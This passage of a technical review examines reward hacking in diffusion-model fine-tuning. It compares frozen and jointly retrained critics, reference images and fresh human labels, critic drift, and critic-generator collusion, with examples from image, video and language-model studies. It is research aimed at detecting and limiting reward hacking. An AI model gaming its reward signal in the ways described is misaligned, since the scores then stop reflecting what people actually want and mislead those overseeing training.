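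The KL penalty did badly in this study, limiting PickScore to 21.84, a gain one eighth as large as Flow-GRPO made without it. Mao and colleagues argue that a strong penalty blocks learning while a weak one fails to prevent hacking, but they give results for only one version and collected no human votes on it. A weaker penalty might have come much closer. The run on both rewards is also a weak baseline, since its PickScore ended below the untuned generator's, which suggests that the text reward dominated.

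### Correction or imitation?

Qwen-Image is a stronger generator than SD3. Training SD3 to make images that a critic cannot distinguish from Qwen-Image's may improve SD3's images just by transferring Qwen-Image's abilities, whether or not PickScore's errors contributed to the problem.

Mao and colleagues' variant of the method makes this explanation more plausible. It replaces PickScore with DINOv2, a vision network that learned from pictures alone, without human choices. DINOv2 stays frozen while a small added network learns to separate references from generated pictures. This network scores the whole picture and a random selection of patches, weighted 7 to 3, and is updated ten times for each generator update.

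Evaluators preferred this variant's pictures to SD3's on all three questions, choosing them 72.4% of the time for aesthetics. They also preferred the variant's quality to that of Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore in 93.5% of comparisons. Its accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.69 on GenEval and from 0.59 to 0.69 on text, while its PickScore rose only slightly, from 21.70 to 21.90. Without PickScore in the reward, the loss of quality disappeared, so most of what people liked seems to have come from the references.

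Two further experiments support this. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, the method made SD3 generate anime pictures, so the critic evidently pushes the generator toward whatever the references have in common. In the other experiment, 200 references worked about as well as 1,000. Similarity to the references, measured with DINO, was 0.621 and 0.619 respectively, compared with 0.592 for SD3. A set that small can convey a general look, but it covers few of the faults a generator might produce.

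Copying alone is not enough to explain the gain, however. Mao and colleagues compared their method with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a generator directly on good pictures, presumably the same references. Evaluators preferred the DINO variant in over 70% of comparisons for both aesthetics and quality.

The gain may still have come from better imitation, because supervised fine-tuning is a weak way to imitate. The generator never learns from its own mistakes. In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned the generator FLUX.1-dev to imitate pictures by Gemini 3 Pro, then computed the distance between the two sets of pictures in the feature space of a vision network. The distance was 18.3 before tuning, 9.6 after supervised fine-tuning, and between 2.2 and 3.8 after further adversarial training.

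The human comparison with supervised fine-tuning also involved only the DINO variant, so it provides no evidence about retraining a preference reward model. A cleaner test would use reference images from SD3 itself, such as ones people had picked from large batches of its output. Any improvement would then have to come from better selection among images SD3 can already generate. Another useful control would add the DINO critic's score to a frozen PickScore, to separate the effect of the references from the effect of changing PickScore.

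The distinction doesn't always matter. A developer with access to a better generator's pictures, and permission to use them, may be content to imitate it, but a laboratory whose generator is already the best has no better one to imitate. *AdvDMD* (2026) adopts Adv-GRPO's idea for generators that need only a few denoising steps. Like Adv-GRPO, it uses a continuously trained discriminator to pull the output towards a set of reference images.

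### The same critic, frozen and retrained

Ma and colleagues treat imitation as the goal. They collected 13,000 images from Gemini 3 Pro, one per prompt, and started FLUX.1-dev with supervised fine-tuning. They then trained it against a critic built from a small vision-language model, updating the critic at every step with Adv-GRPO's adversarial loss.

They also ran the control that Adv-GRPO lacks, a frozen critic. They trained a second critic with the same architecture to prefer the same Gemini pictures over the generator's own. After one pass through the data, they froze this critic and trained the generator on its gradient.

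| Training | Steps | UniGenBench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.8 | 76.7 | 8.71 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 58.2 | 80.3 | 9.28 |
| Frozen critic | 50 | 59.8 | 81.7 | 10.18 |
| Frozen critic | 400 | 58.0 | 80.4 | 8.90 |
| Retrained critic | 400 | 62.2 | 84.1 | 10.82 |
| Retrained critic | 800 | 63.4 | 84.6 | 11.17 |

(DPG-Bench, like UniGenBench, tests how well pictures follow detailed prompts. The researchers turned guidance off for this comparison, so the scores are lower than usual.)

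The frozen critic improved the generator for 50 steps, but nearly all of that gain was gone by step 400, even though the critic's own reward kept rising. With the retrained critic, the generator was still improving at step 2,000, as measured by UnifiedReward. Of the image studies discussed here, this one isolates the effect of retraining most clearly.

Its weakness is the frozen critic, which was trained on only 13,000 pairs and no human choices. Ma and colleagues say that such a critic is too weak to give robust guidance. A frozen HPSv3, trained on over a million pictures, might stay useful much longer. The measurements are also all automatic, and Gemini's pictures probably score highly on them, so imitating Gemini more closely would raise every score.

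The researchers next trained on HPSv3 and the retrained critic together. Training on HPSv3's gradient alone had produced over-saturated pictures with unnatural fine patterns, while the published examples from the combined run look more natural. The combined run also scored higher than HPSv3 alone on UniGenBench (60.9 against 58.5) and even on HPSv3 (12.94 against 12.21).

Ma and colleagues say that training on HPSv3 alone significantly degraded the UniGenBench and DPG-Bench scores. The scores were lower than with the retrained critic alone but slightly higher than the supervised model's, so if the run started from that model, training improved them slightly. The evidence of reward hacking comes from the generated images rather than from these scores.

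Ma and colleagues also tested a reinforcement-learning version, which uses the critic's score without its gradient. In this version, adding the retrained critic to HPSv3 raised UniGenBench from 61.3 to 64.3 but lowered the HPSv3 score from 12.56 to 11.75, an ordinary trade-off between two goals. Both combinations keep HPSv3 fixed while a separate critic adapts, so the adversarial updates cannot erase what HPSv3 learned from people.

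### Retraining does not replace restraint

The reinforcement-learning version of FAIL learned quickly but collapsed after about 450 steps, even though its critic was up to date. Ma and colleagues stabilised it by leaving out any picture whose estimated KL divergence from the original generator was more than two standard deviations above the batch average, and training then ran for 800 steps. Without supervised fine-tuning first, this version could collapse within about 100 steps.

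*CoRe* reports a similar failure in video. Its critic scores the generator's half-finished, compressed videos, and hacking is unusually fast in this setting. Against a frozen critic, with no other restraint, videos began to blur around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. Retraining the critic on current samples delayed the degradation but did not prevent it. In one such run, the average of six quality measures fell from 82.0 at step 350 to 71.9 at step 450, mainly because the videos became nearly motionless.

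The full method adds several restraints. The generator gets no extra reward for scoring higher than a real video for the same prompt. Two other terms keep the generator's internal features close to those of real videos and continue its original training on real data. The critic also learns from real videos that people would call poor, so it has to rank quality as well as detect generated videos.

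With all of this, the average reached 84.1 at step 600, up from 81.4 for the untuned generator. Most of the gain came from increased motion, while the image-quality score fell from 67.9 to 64.4. The result supports the combination, but because several parts changed together, it is hard to tell how much the retraining contributed.

### Real photographs as references

*AdaGen* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of copying a better generator because its references are real images. It also freezes the generator and jointly trains only the critic and a small network that learns to choose the sampler's settings at each step, such as the guidance scale and how much noise to remove.

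One study compared three rewards. Optimizing for FID, the distance between the generated set and real photographs, gave a good score of 2.56, but many of the pictures looked poor. Using a pre-trained reward model led to pictures in one similar style with little variety. The third reward came from an adversarial critic, retrained throughout to tell real pictures from generated ones, and it led to more varied and more realistic pictures. Controlling a few sampling settings was evidently enough to cause reward hacking, even without changes to the generator's weights.

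The evidence about variety consists of sample pictures. The main results use FID. With the adversarial critic, one diffusion model improved from 3.31 to 2.19 at 16 steps, and Stable Diffusion improved from 9.03 to 8.14 at 32 steps. But FID measures resemblance to real photographs, which is what the critic learned to detect, and earlier comparisons found that people's preferences can contradict FID. The experiment shows that a critic retrained along with the generator can be harder to exploit than a fixed one, but not that people prefer the resulting images.

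Even this critic becomes exploitable once training ends and its weights stop changing. Ni and colleagues used the finished critic to pick the best of several attempts at each image. For one generator, FID improved from 1.94 with one repeat to 1.81 with three, then worsened to 1.90 with six. The differences are small but fit the usual pattern of over-optimisation, perhaps because the chosen images were less varied.

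### A critic that grows in stages

Co-evolution means something quite different in *FinPercep-RM* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on super-resolution, which turns a small or blurred photograph into a sharp, larger one. The critic starts as CLIP-IQA, an automatic scorer of picture quality that tends to overlook local faults. In stages, it gains parts that map where the faults are, and this map feeds into the overall score.

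These parts were trained on 30,000 pictures made by pasting regions from the output of super-resolution models into clean originals, so the location of each fault was known. The generator trains first against the simple critic and moves to stricter versions as they become available.

The staging addresses unstable training rather than an outdated critic. Using the finished critic from the start made the reward erratic and slowed learning. On one test set, the generator's MUSIQ quality score was 71.8 before tuning, 70.5 after training on CLIP-IQA, 72.0 after training with the finished critic from the start, and 73.5 after training in stages. In a user study, people preferred the final generator to the untuned one 78.9% of the time for realism and 76.8% for fidelity.

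The critic's training set is fixed and never includes images the generator makes during the run. If the generator produces a kind of fault that is not among the 30,000 examples, there is no particular reason to expect later stages of the critic to catch it. In this respect FinPercep-RM belongs with the better frozen critics, although it is introduced in stages.

One of its safeguards would suit any critic that changes during training. The main loss constrains only the order of the scores, so their scale could drift from stage to stage. Another term keeps the scores of the clean originals close to their scores from the unmodified CLIP-IQA. A uniform shift would not affect GRPO, but a reward of 0.6 early in the run would not be comparable with 0.6 later.

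### Fresh human choices

When a critic learns from references, every generated picture counts as a negative example, however good it is. New human comparisons can separate the generator's better pictures from its worse ones and show when its pictures have become better than the references.

The idea is older than its use in image generation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using a reward model that learned from comparisons of short clips. They normally collected comparisons throughout training. When they used only comparisons from the beginning, agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, an agent could learn to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips, which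 did not cover situations the agent reached later.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated both a language model and its preference model roughly once a week with new human comparisons. The technical report on Seedream 2.0 (2025), ByteDance's image generator, describes a similar cycle. ByteDance tunes the generator on the existing reward models, has people label the tuned generator's pictures, trains a new reward model that takes the generator's failures into account, and tunes the generator again. These critics change between rounds of training, while an adversarial critic can change at every step.

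Kim and Sim call it impractical to collect human feedback during training. *CoRe* likewise argues that methods that depend on new labels cannot keep up with a generator that, within a few hundred updates, produces images unlike those the critic was trained on.

In FAIL, one training step took about 53 seconds, of which retraining the critic on references took 0.8, or about 1.5%. At the pace of HPSv2's annotators, a team of 50 could supply about 8,100 comparisons a day. In those 24 hours, a generator training at FAIL's speed would take about 1,600 steps, all against the old critic. FAIL's frozen critic had stopped being useful well before step 400.

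People cannot label images fast enough to keep up with a generator that trains continuously, but training can pause while they work. The generator's weights do not go out of date in the meantime, and the computers can run other jobs. A day's delay every few hundred steps would be a nuisance for a small experiment, though a laboratory preparing a major release could plan around it.

The delay also depends on how many comparisons each round needs. The same team could make 400 in about half an hour. That may be enough to train a critic to detect one conspicuous fault, since Hong and colleagues trained a useful fault detector on about 200 examples, but it is probably too few to update the critic's taste more generally. Ban and colleagues' preference model gave much better results with 100,000 votes than with 10,000, although they trained it from scratch, and a critic that already works may need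 fewer. Developers should mix new comparisons with old ones to limit forgetting.

| | Reference images | Fresh human choices |
|---|---|---|
| What the critic learns | How references differ from the generator's pictures | Which of the generator's pictures people prefer |
| Delay | Under a second per step in FAIL | Minutes to days per round |
| Main cost | Obtaining good references once | Paying annotators in every round |
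| If the generator surpasses the references | The critic penalises the improvement | Annotators can reward it |

A developer could combine the two sources by retraining the critic on references during each round, then stopping the generator and asking people to compare its latest pictures before continuing. When Adv-GRPO's trigger fires, the developer could also ask people to judge the pictures, instead of assuming that a generated picture that outscores a reference must be worse. None of the studies discussed here tested such a combination or compared references with fresh human choices on the same image generator.

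## Does a jointly trained critic still measure human preference?

PickScore is first trained to predict which picture a person would choose. Adversarial training then trains it to distinguish reference images from the generator's output, using a loss that includes no human choices. Supporters of joint training expect this to bring the critic closer to human preference, since the references are good pictures. Those who prefer a frozen critic worry about critic drift, in which the critic's own updates reduce its agreement with human judgement.

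### What an ideal adversarial critic measures

The formula for an ideal adversarial critic, given earlier, follows from the critic's loss. A picture x with a score of R contributes this much to it:

−p_ref(x) · log R − p_gen(x) · log(1 − R)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to R is zero, so p_ref(x) / R = p_gen(x) / (1 − R). Solving for R gives the ideal critic:

R(x) = p_ref(x) / ( p_ref(x) + p_gen(x) )

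The critic scores a picture above one half if it is more common among the references than in the generator's output, and below one half if it is less common. Once the two distributions match, every picture scores one half, so the critic can no longer rank them. Near that point, GRPO amplifies the small score differences that remain, which may be mostly noise.

The critic's log-odds are

log( R / (1 − R) ) = log p_ref(x) − log p_gen(x)

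The difference between two scores from a preference reward model predicts which picture a person would pick, while the difference between two log-odds from the jointly trained critic shows only which picture the generator under-produces more. The two rankings often agree just after the generator has learned an obvious hack, because the hacked pictures are both unpopular and over-produced, but they are less likely to agree later.

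### One error repaired, another introduced

In the example with three kinds of picture, the generator tuned at β = 0.5 makes over-saturated pictures 54% of the time. Suppose the references are 30% ordinary, 69% good and 1% over-saturated.

| | True value to people | Share of references | Share of output | Original critic's score | Ideal adversarial critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.79 |
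| Good | 1 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Over-saturated | −2 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 3 | 0.02 |

After one update, the critic correctly ranks over-saturated pictures last, but it now ranks ordinary pictures above good ones. The generator makes ordinary pictures at about a quarter of their rate among the references and good pictures at about half of theirs, so ordinary pictures are more underrepresented.

The generator can still improve under this critic. If training multiplies each picture's current probability by R / (1 − R), the generator ends up producing exactly the reference mix. The mean true value of its pictures is then 0.67, up from −0.69 before the update and above the base model's 0.37. The high score for ordinary pictures brings their share back up from 8% to 30%. Because the critic's ranking is right for imitating the references even though it mispredicts human choice, better pictures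 do not show that the critic still measures preference.

The error becomes harmful when the generator is better than its references. For example, a generator might make 10% ordinary, 89% good and 1% over-saturated pictures, with a mean true value of 0.87. The ideal critic would score these three kinds 0.75, 0.44 and 0.50. Good pictures rank last, below over-saturated ones, so training pulls the generator's mean true value back towards 0.67.

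Adv-GRPO's critic was probably far from this ideal. In the reward curves that Mao and colleagues published, the references always scored lower on average than the generated pictures, which cannot happen under an ideal critic. If the curves show the updated critic's scores, that critic may have kept much of PickScore's original ranking, though the curves cannot show how much.

### Where the labels come from

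Joint training covers several procedures that differ in what supplies the critic's labels.

| Source of labels | Can it correct a steady bias in the critic? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| New human choices | Yes | Too few choices, or forgetting older kinds of picture |
| Reference images | Yes, if the references lack the fault | Scoring resemblance to the references instead of preference |
| The critic's own judgements | No | Confirming existing biases |
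| The generator's objective or progress | No | Rewarding whatever the generator already makes |

New human choices are the only labels that directly measure preference. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a training loop that uses new feedback when the true reward is unknown but can be measured on new samples. Each round collects feedback on samples from the current model, fits a reward function to it, and tunes the model on that function plus a bonus for exploring unfamiliar outputs. The feedback affects the model only through the fitted reward.

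People do not have to label every example. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a language model to write critiques and uses a second model, MetaRM, to score them. In each iteration, MetaRM first learns from examples with human critiques, then scores the language model's critiques of separate examples that have none. Those scores are used to train the language model. The developer of an image generator could similarly have people judge a small share of each batch and let the updated critic score the rest.

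Reference images are the right labels when the goal is to resemble them. *RAPID^3* (2025) trains small networks that speed up an image generator, and its positive examples are images from the same generator without acceleration. A critic that detects any difference between the accelerated and unaccelerated images therefore measures the harm done by the acceleration. The method adds the score from this jointly trained critic to that of a pre-trained image reward model. In Adv-GRPO, by contrast, the references stand in for human taste, and a difference from them may be an improvement.

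### How a critic and a generator can collude

Collusion occurs when the critic's updates reinforce the generator's exploits, so training settles on pictures that score well but people dislike. It can happen without intent and requires only that the labels depend on what the critic already scores highly or what the generator already makes.

Suppose we train the critic using every picture that scores above the current average as a positive example and every other picture as a negative one. In the three-picture example at β = 0.5, the average score is about 2. Over-saturated pictures score 3 and become positive examples, while good pictures score 1 and become negative ones. Training on these labels widens the gap between their scores, which pushes the generator further toward over-saturated pictures.

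Labelling the generator's later outputs as better than its earlier ones can have the same effect. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) builds comparisons from a language model's answers before and after a round of training. If a critic learns to favour the later output, its ideal score for an output is the probability under the later model divided by the sum of the probabilities under the earlier and later models. With the base model as the earlier one and the generator tuned at β = 0.5 as the later one, the score is 0.12 for ordinary pictures, 0.49 for good ones and 0.98 for over-saturated ones. The method works if each round of training improves the output, but after a round of reward hacking it trains the critic to give hacked outputs higher scores.

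The most direct case is a critic trained on the generator's own objective, such as maximising the average score. The critic can then raise the average by giving higher scores to whatever the generator makes most often. The objective doesn't penalise this, and it includes no information about human preference.

An adversarial critic instead lowers the scores of pictures the generator over-produces. This makes collusion much harder, which is an advantage of reference images over self-generated labels. The critic can still drift, but towards higher scores for pictures that resemble the references, rather than for what the generator already tends to produce.

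In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues conclude that training a critic and policy together requires either outside human preferences or strict competition between them. They cite URPO, a method that trains one language model as both policy and judge, as evidence that self-generated rewards alone often fail to produce a reliable judge. They also report Wolf and colleagues' finding that repeatedly updating a reward model reduces over-optimisation only for certain choices of how to update it and which data to carry over between rounds.

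### What happened to co-trained language reward models

Some language-model studies have measured the critic itself after joint training. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) jointly trained a language model and a reward model on mathematics problems. The reward model receives the problem, the correct answer and the language model's attempt.

The reward model's labels came from a rule-based answer checker. On a test set, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct (96%), but it accepted only 63% of the 549 correct solutions. Cooper therefore uses accepted solutions as positive examples and does not treat rejection as evidence of an error. For a negative example, a language model rewrites an accepted solution to reach a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the answer no longer matches.

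The reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark, VerifyBench, stayed near 89.7% throughout training, varying by less than half a point. With a frozen reward model, by contrast, training collapsed around step 120, when rewards jumped to nearly 1 while accuracy on a separate mathematics test fell. On five benchmarks, the Qwen2.5 model's average accuracy was 58.0% with Cooper and 57.5% with the rule-based checker as the reward. (The paper gives 38.9% for the frozen reward model, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%.)

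This is good evidence that joint training does not have to damage a critic. It does not settle the question for pictures, because Cooper's labels are almost always correct and no comparable program can check whether people will like a picture. Cooper also did only slightly better than using the checker directly, which suggests that most of the benefit came from having a reliable source of labels.

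Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, tested a reward model that learns from its own judgements. In their method, SAVE, a language model writes several answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The reward model also has an added output, the anchor, which predicts the average score for that prompt. Answers that score well above the anchor become positive examples, those well below it become negative ones, and those close to it are discarded. The required distance from the anchor shrinks as training proceeds.

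The researchers evaluated the updated reward models on six benchmarks, including PPE Preference, which tests agreement with human preferences. They also tried a simpler version whose anchor is the average score of the current answers instead of a learned prediction.

| Reward model | Language model trained with it | Average of six benchmarks | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | – | 76.0 | 68.4 |
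| Simple anchor | Qwen2.5 | 69.0 | 62.4 |
| Simple anchor | Qwen3 | 68.6 | 60.0 |
| SAVE | Qwen2.5 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| SAVE | Qwen3 | 77.3 | 68.6 |

With the simple anchor, the critic clearly drifted, and its agreement on PPE Preference fell by 6.0 and 8.4 points. SAVE avoided most of this drift, but with Qwen2.5 its average score rose while its agreement with human preferences fell by 0.9 points, which may be noise. Still, a reward model can improve on a general test while getting no better, or slightly worse, at predicting human choices.

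SAVE's gains need an explanation, since a critic's own judgements contain no new information about what people prefer. Self-training may reduce random errors by making the reward model more consistent across similar answers. It could not remove a systematic bias, because the biased scores would supply the labels. The margin of safety is also small for a method with no outside labels. The learned anchor is trained toward the same average that the simple version uses directly, yet this modest change in method made the difference between a small gain and a large loss.

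Training the reward model on new choices does not guarantee stability either. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a language model writes sixteen answers to each of 64 prompts, and a simulator of human feedback chooses between two randomly selected answers to each prompt. The reward model learns from these 64 choices before the language model's next update. Earlier methods with similar online updates got sharply worse after some number of batches, even though the simulator kept supplying new choices. The paper credits an adjustment called an "affirmative nudge" with preventing this.

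### Safeguards against critic drift

Adv-GRPO updates PickScore's last two vision layers at a low learning rate, which leaves most of the network unchanged. But every image's score depends on those layers, so changing them can still change how PickScore ranks images. A low learning rate makes each update small, but the updates can add up. If they keep pointing the same way, 1,000 steps at this rate can move a weight as far as 50 steps at a rate twenty times higher.

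Adv-GRPO retrains the critic based on how well the generator scores, not on whether retraining improves how well the critic predicts human choices. It would be more useful to keep an update only if the critic's accuracy on held-out human choices does not fall, and otherwise restore the previous weights. Developers would then need a second set of human choices for the final evaluation, because they would have used the first to select updates.

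*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrained a reward model for text summaries at intervals and judged the results with a gold reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Retraining after every 10,000 samples worked significantly worse than retraining less often, even at the same KL divergence from the original model. The paper suggests that the value function needs time to adjust to each new reward model. GRPO has no value function, so the best interval for an image generator trained with GRPO may be shorter.

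Each update can also replay some of the human comparisons that originally trained the critic. In the three-picture example, suppose the adversarial loss gains an equally weighted Bradley–Terry term for ordinary against good pictures. People choose the good picture 73% of the time, as a difference of 1 in value implies. The best scores are then about 0.72 for good pictures, 0.58 for ordinary ones and 0.02 for over-saturated ones, which is the correct order. The references correct the error on over-saturated pictures, and the old human choices prevent the new error on ordinary ones.

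*Mutual-Taught* offers some support for replay. Its language model did better when the reward model learned from both before-and-after comparisons and data labelled by the original reward model than when it learned from either alone. The researchers suggest that the older data prevent forgetting. But the original reward model labelled those data, so replaying them preserves its mistakes as well as its knowledge. Replaying PickScore's original comparisons would preserve human choices, though only about the kinds of picture people had already compared.

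A frozen copy of the original critic can score the same pictures as the updated one. If the two disagree, the critic has changed, but the disagreement doesn't show which version is right. In the three-picture example, they disagree on every pair, and the original is right about ordinary against good pictures while the update is right about the other two pairs. The two versions can also agree and both be wrong, because Hong and colleagues found that existing image reward models share a blind spot for structural faults. A frozen copy is most useful for choosing which pairs to show to people.

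*RAPID^3* and some of the FAIL runs freeze the preference model and add a separate adversarial critic. This preserves what the preference model learned, but the combined ranking can still change as the adversarial critic changes, and the preference model's old errors remain in the summed score.

### Why the reward curve cannot show drift

If the critic changes during training, its scores can't be compared across the run. For example, the ideal adversarial critic scores the same good picture 0.64 when 38% of the generator's pictures are good, and 0.44 when 89% are.

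The average score can therefore fall while the generator improves. A generator that exactly matches the references has an average score of 0.50 and a mean true value of 0.67, while the better generator described earlier has 0.47 and 0.87. Similarly, Cooper's average reward stayed around 0.5 while the language model's accuracy rose, because the reward model kept changing too.

The same version of the critic has to score pictures from two stages of a run for the scores to be comparable. Saving the critic's weights and a sample of pictures every hundred steps makes this possible afterwards. This puts the scores on the same scale but doesn't correct the critic's errors, since a critic that has drifted from human preference will apply them consistently to every picture.

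### An experiment that would measure drift

None of the image studies discussed here reports how accurately a jointly trained critic predicts held-out human choices. Mao and colleagues asked people to compare the finished pictures, but did not report the updated PickScore's accuracy in the main text or the appendix. Their result doesn't show whether the updated critic still measures human preference, because a generator can improve under a critic that has become worse at predicting preference, as in the three-picture example.

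Researchers could start by testing the critic on existing human choices, which are plentiful; Ban and colleagues used millions of votes. But accuracy on those choices is weak evidence of how well the critic will work in training, where it mostly compares pictures from a single generator. The critic in *DiT-Reward* beat HPSv3 on all four preference benchmarks, yet reward hacking appeared at a similar stage when a generator was trained on either one.

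The test therefore also needs to include human choices between the generator's current pictures. The example shows how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ. The table gives each critic's accuracy on different kinds of random pairs, where the correct choice is the picture with the higher true value.

| Critic | Pairs from the base model | Pairs from the tuned generator |
|---|---|---|
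| Original | 96% | 11% |
| Ideal adversarial | 4% | 89% |
| Adversarial with replay | 100% | 100% |

The adversarial update would look like a serious failure in a study that tested only the base model's pictures, but like a success in one that tested only the tuned generator's.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) shows what testing on current output looks like for language models. It compared a reward with the true correctness of all 25,600 answers that a model gave during a run, and the gap between them stayed flat. An answer key supplied the labels there. For pictures, people would have to supply them, which calls for a more economical design:

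1. Train the same generator several times with each of four critics: frozen, updated on references, updated on references with replay, and updated on new human choices. Repeated runs show how much the results vary by chance.
2. Save the critic and the generator at five points in each run.
3. At each point, generate pairs of pictures for prompts not used in training. Score every pair with both the saved critic and the original one.
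4. Have people judge, without seeing any scores, the pairs on which the two critics disagree.
5. Test every saved critic on a fixed set of older human choices as well.

The fourth step saves most of the labelling. When two critics pick the same picture, they are either both right or both wrong, so the pair cannot affect the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, about 620 pairs are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy, but people need to judge only the 125 or so on which the critics disagree. Repeating the comparison at five stages of a training run would take about 625 judgements, less than an hour's work for a team the size of HPSv2's. A smaller random sample of all pairs would measure each critic's absolute accuracy.

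As the generator's pictures become more alike during a run, people agree less about them, and any critic's accuracy may fall. A fall in the updated critic's accuracy is therefore evidence of drift only if it is measured relative to the frozen original's accuracy on the same pairs.

Two more tests would help identify the cause. People could compare generated pictures with references, to show whether the critic still favours references after the generator has surpassed them. The researchers could also have each critic score pictures from other runs. If people like two generators' pictures equally but a critic gives higher scores to those from the generator it trained with, the cause is probably collusion. Lower scores would instead suggest an adversarial critic that penalises whatever its generator makes most often.
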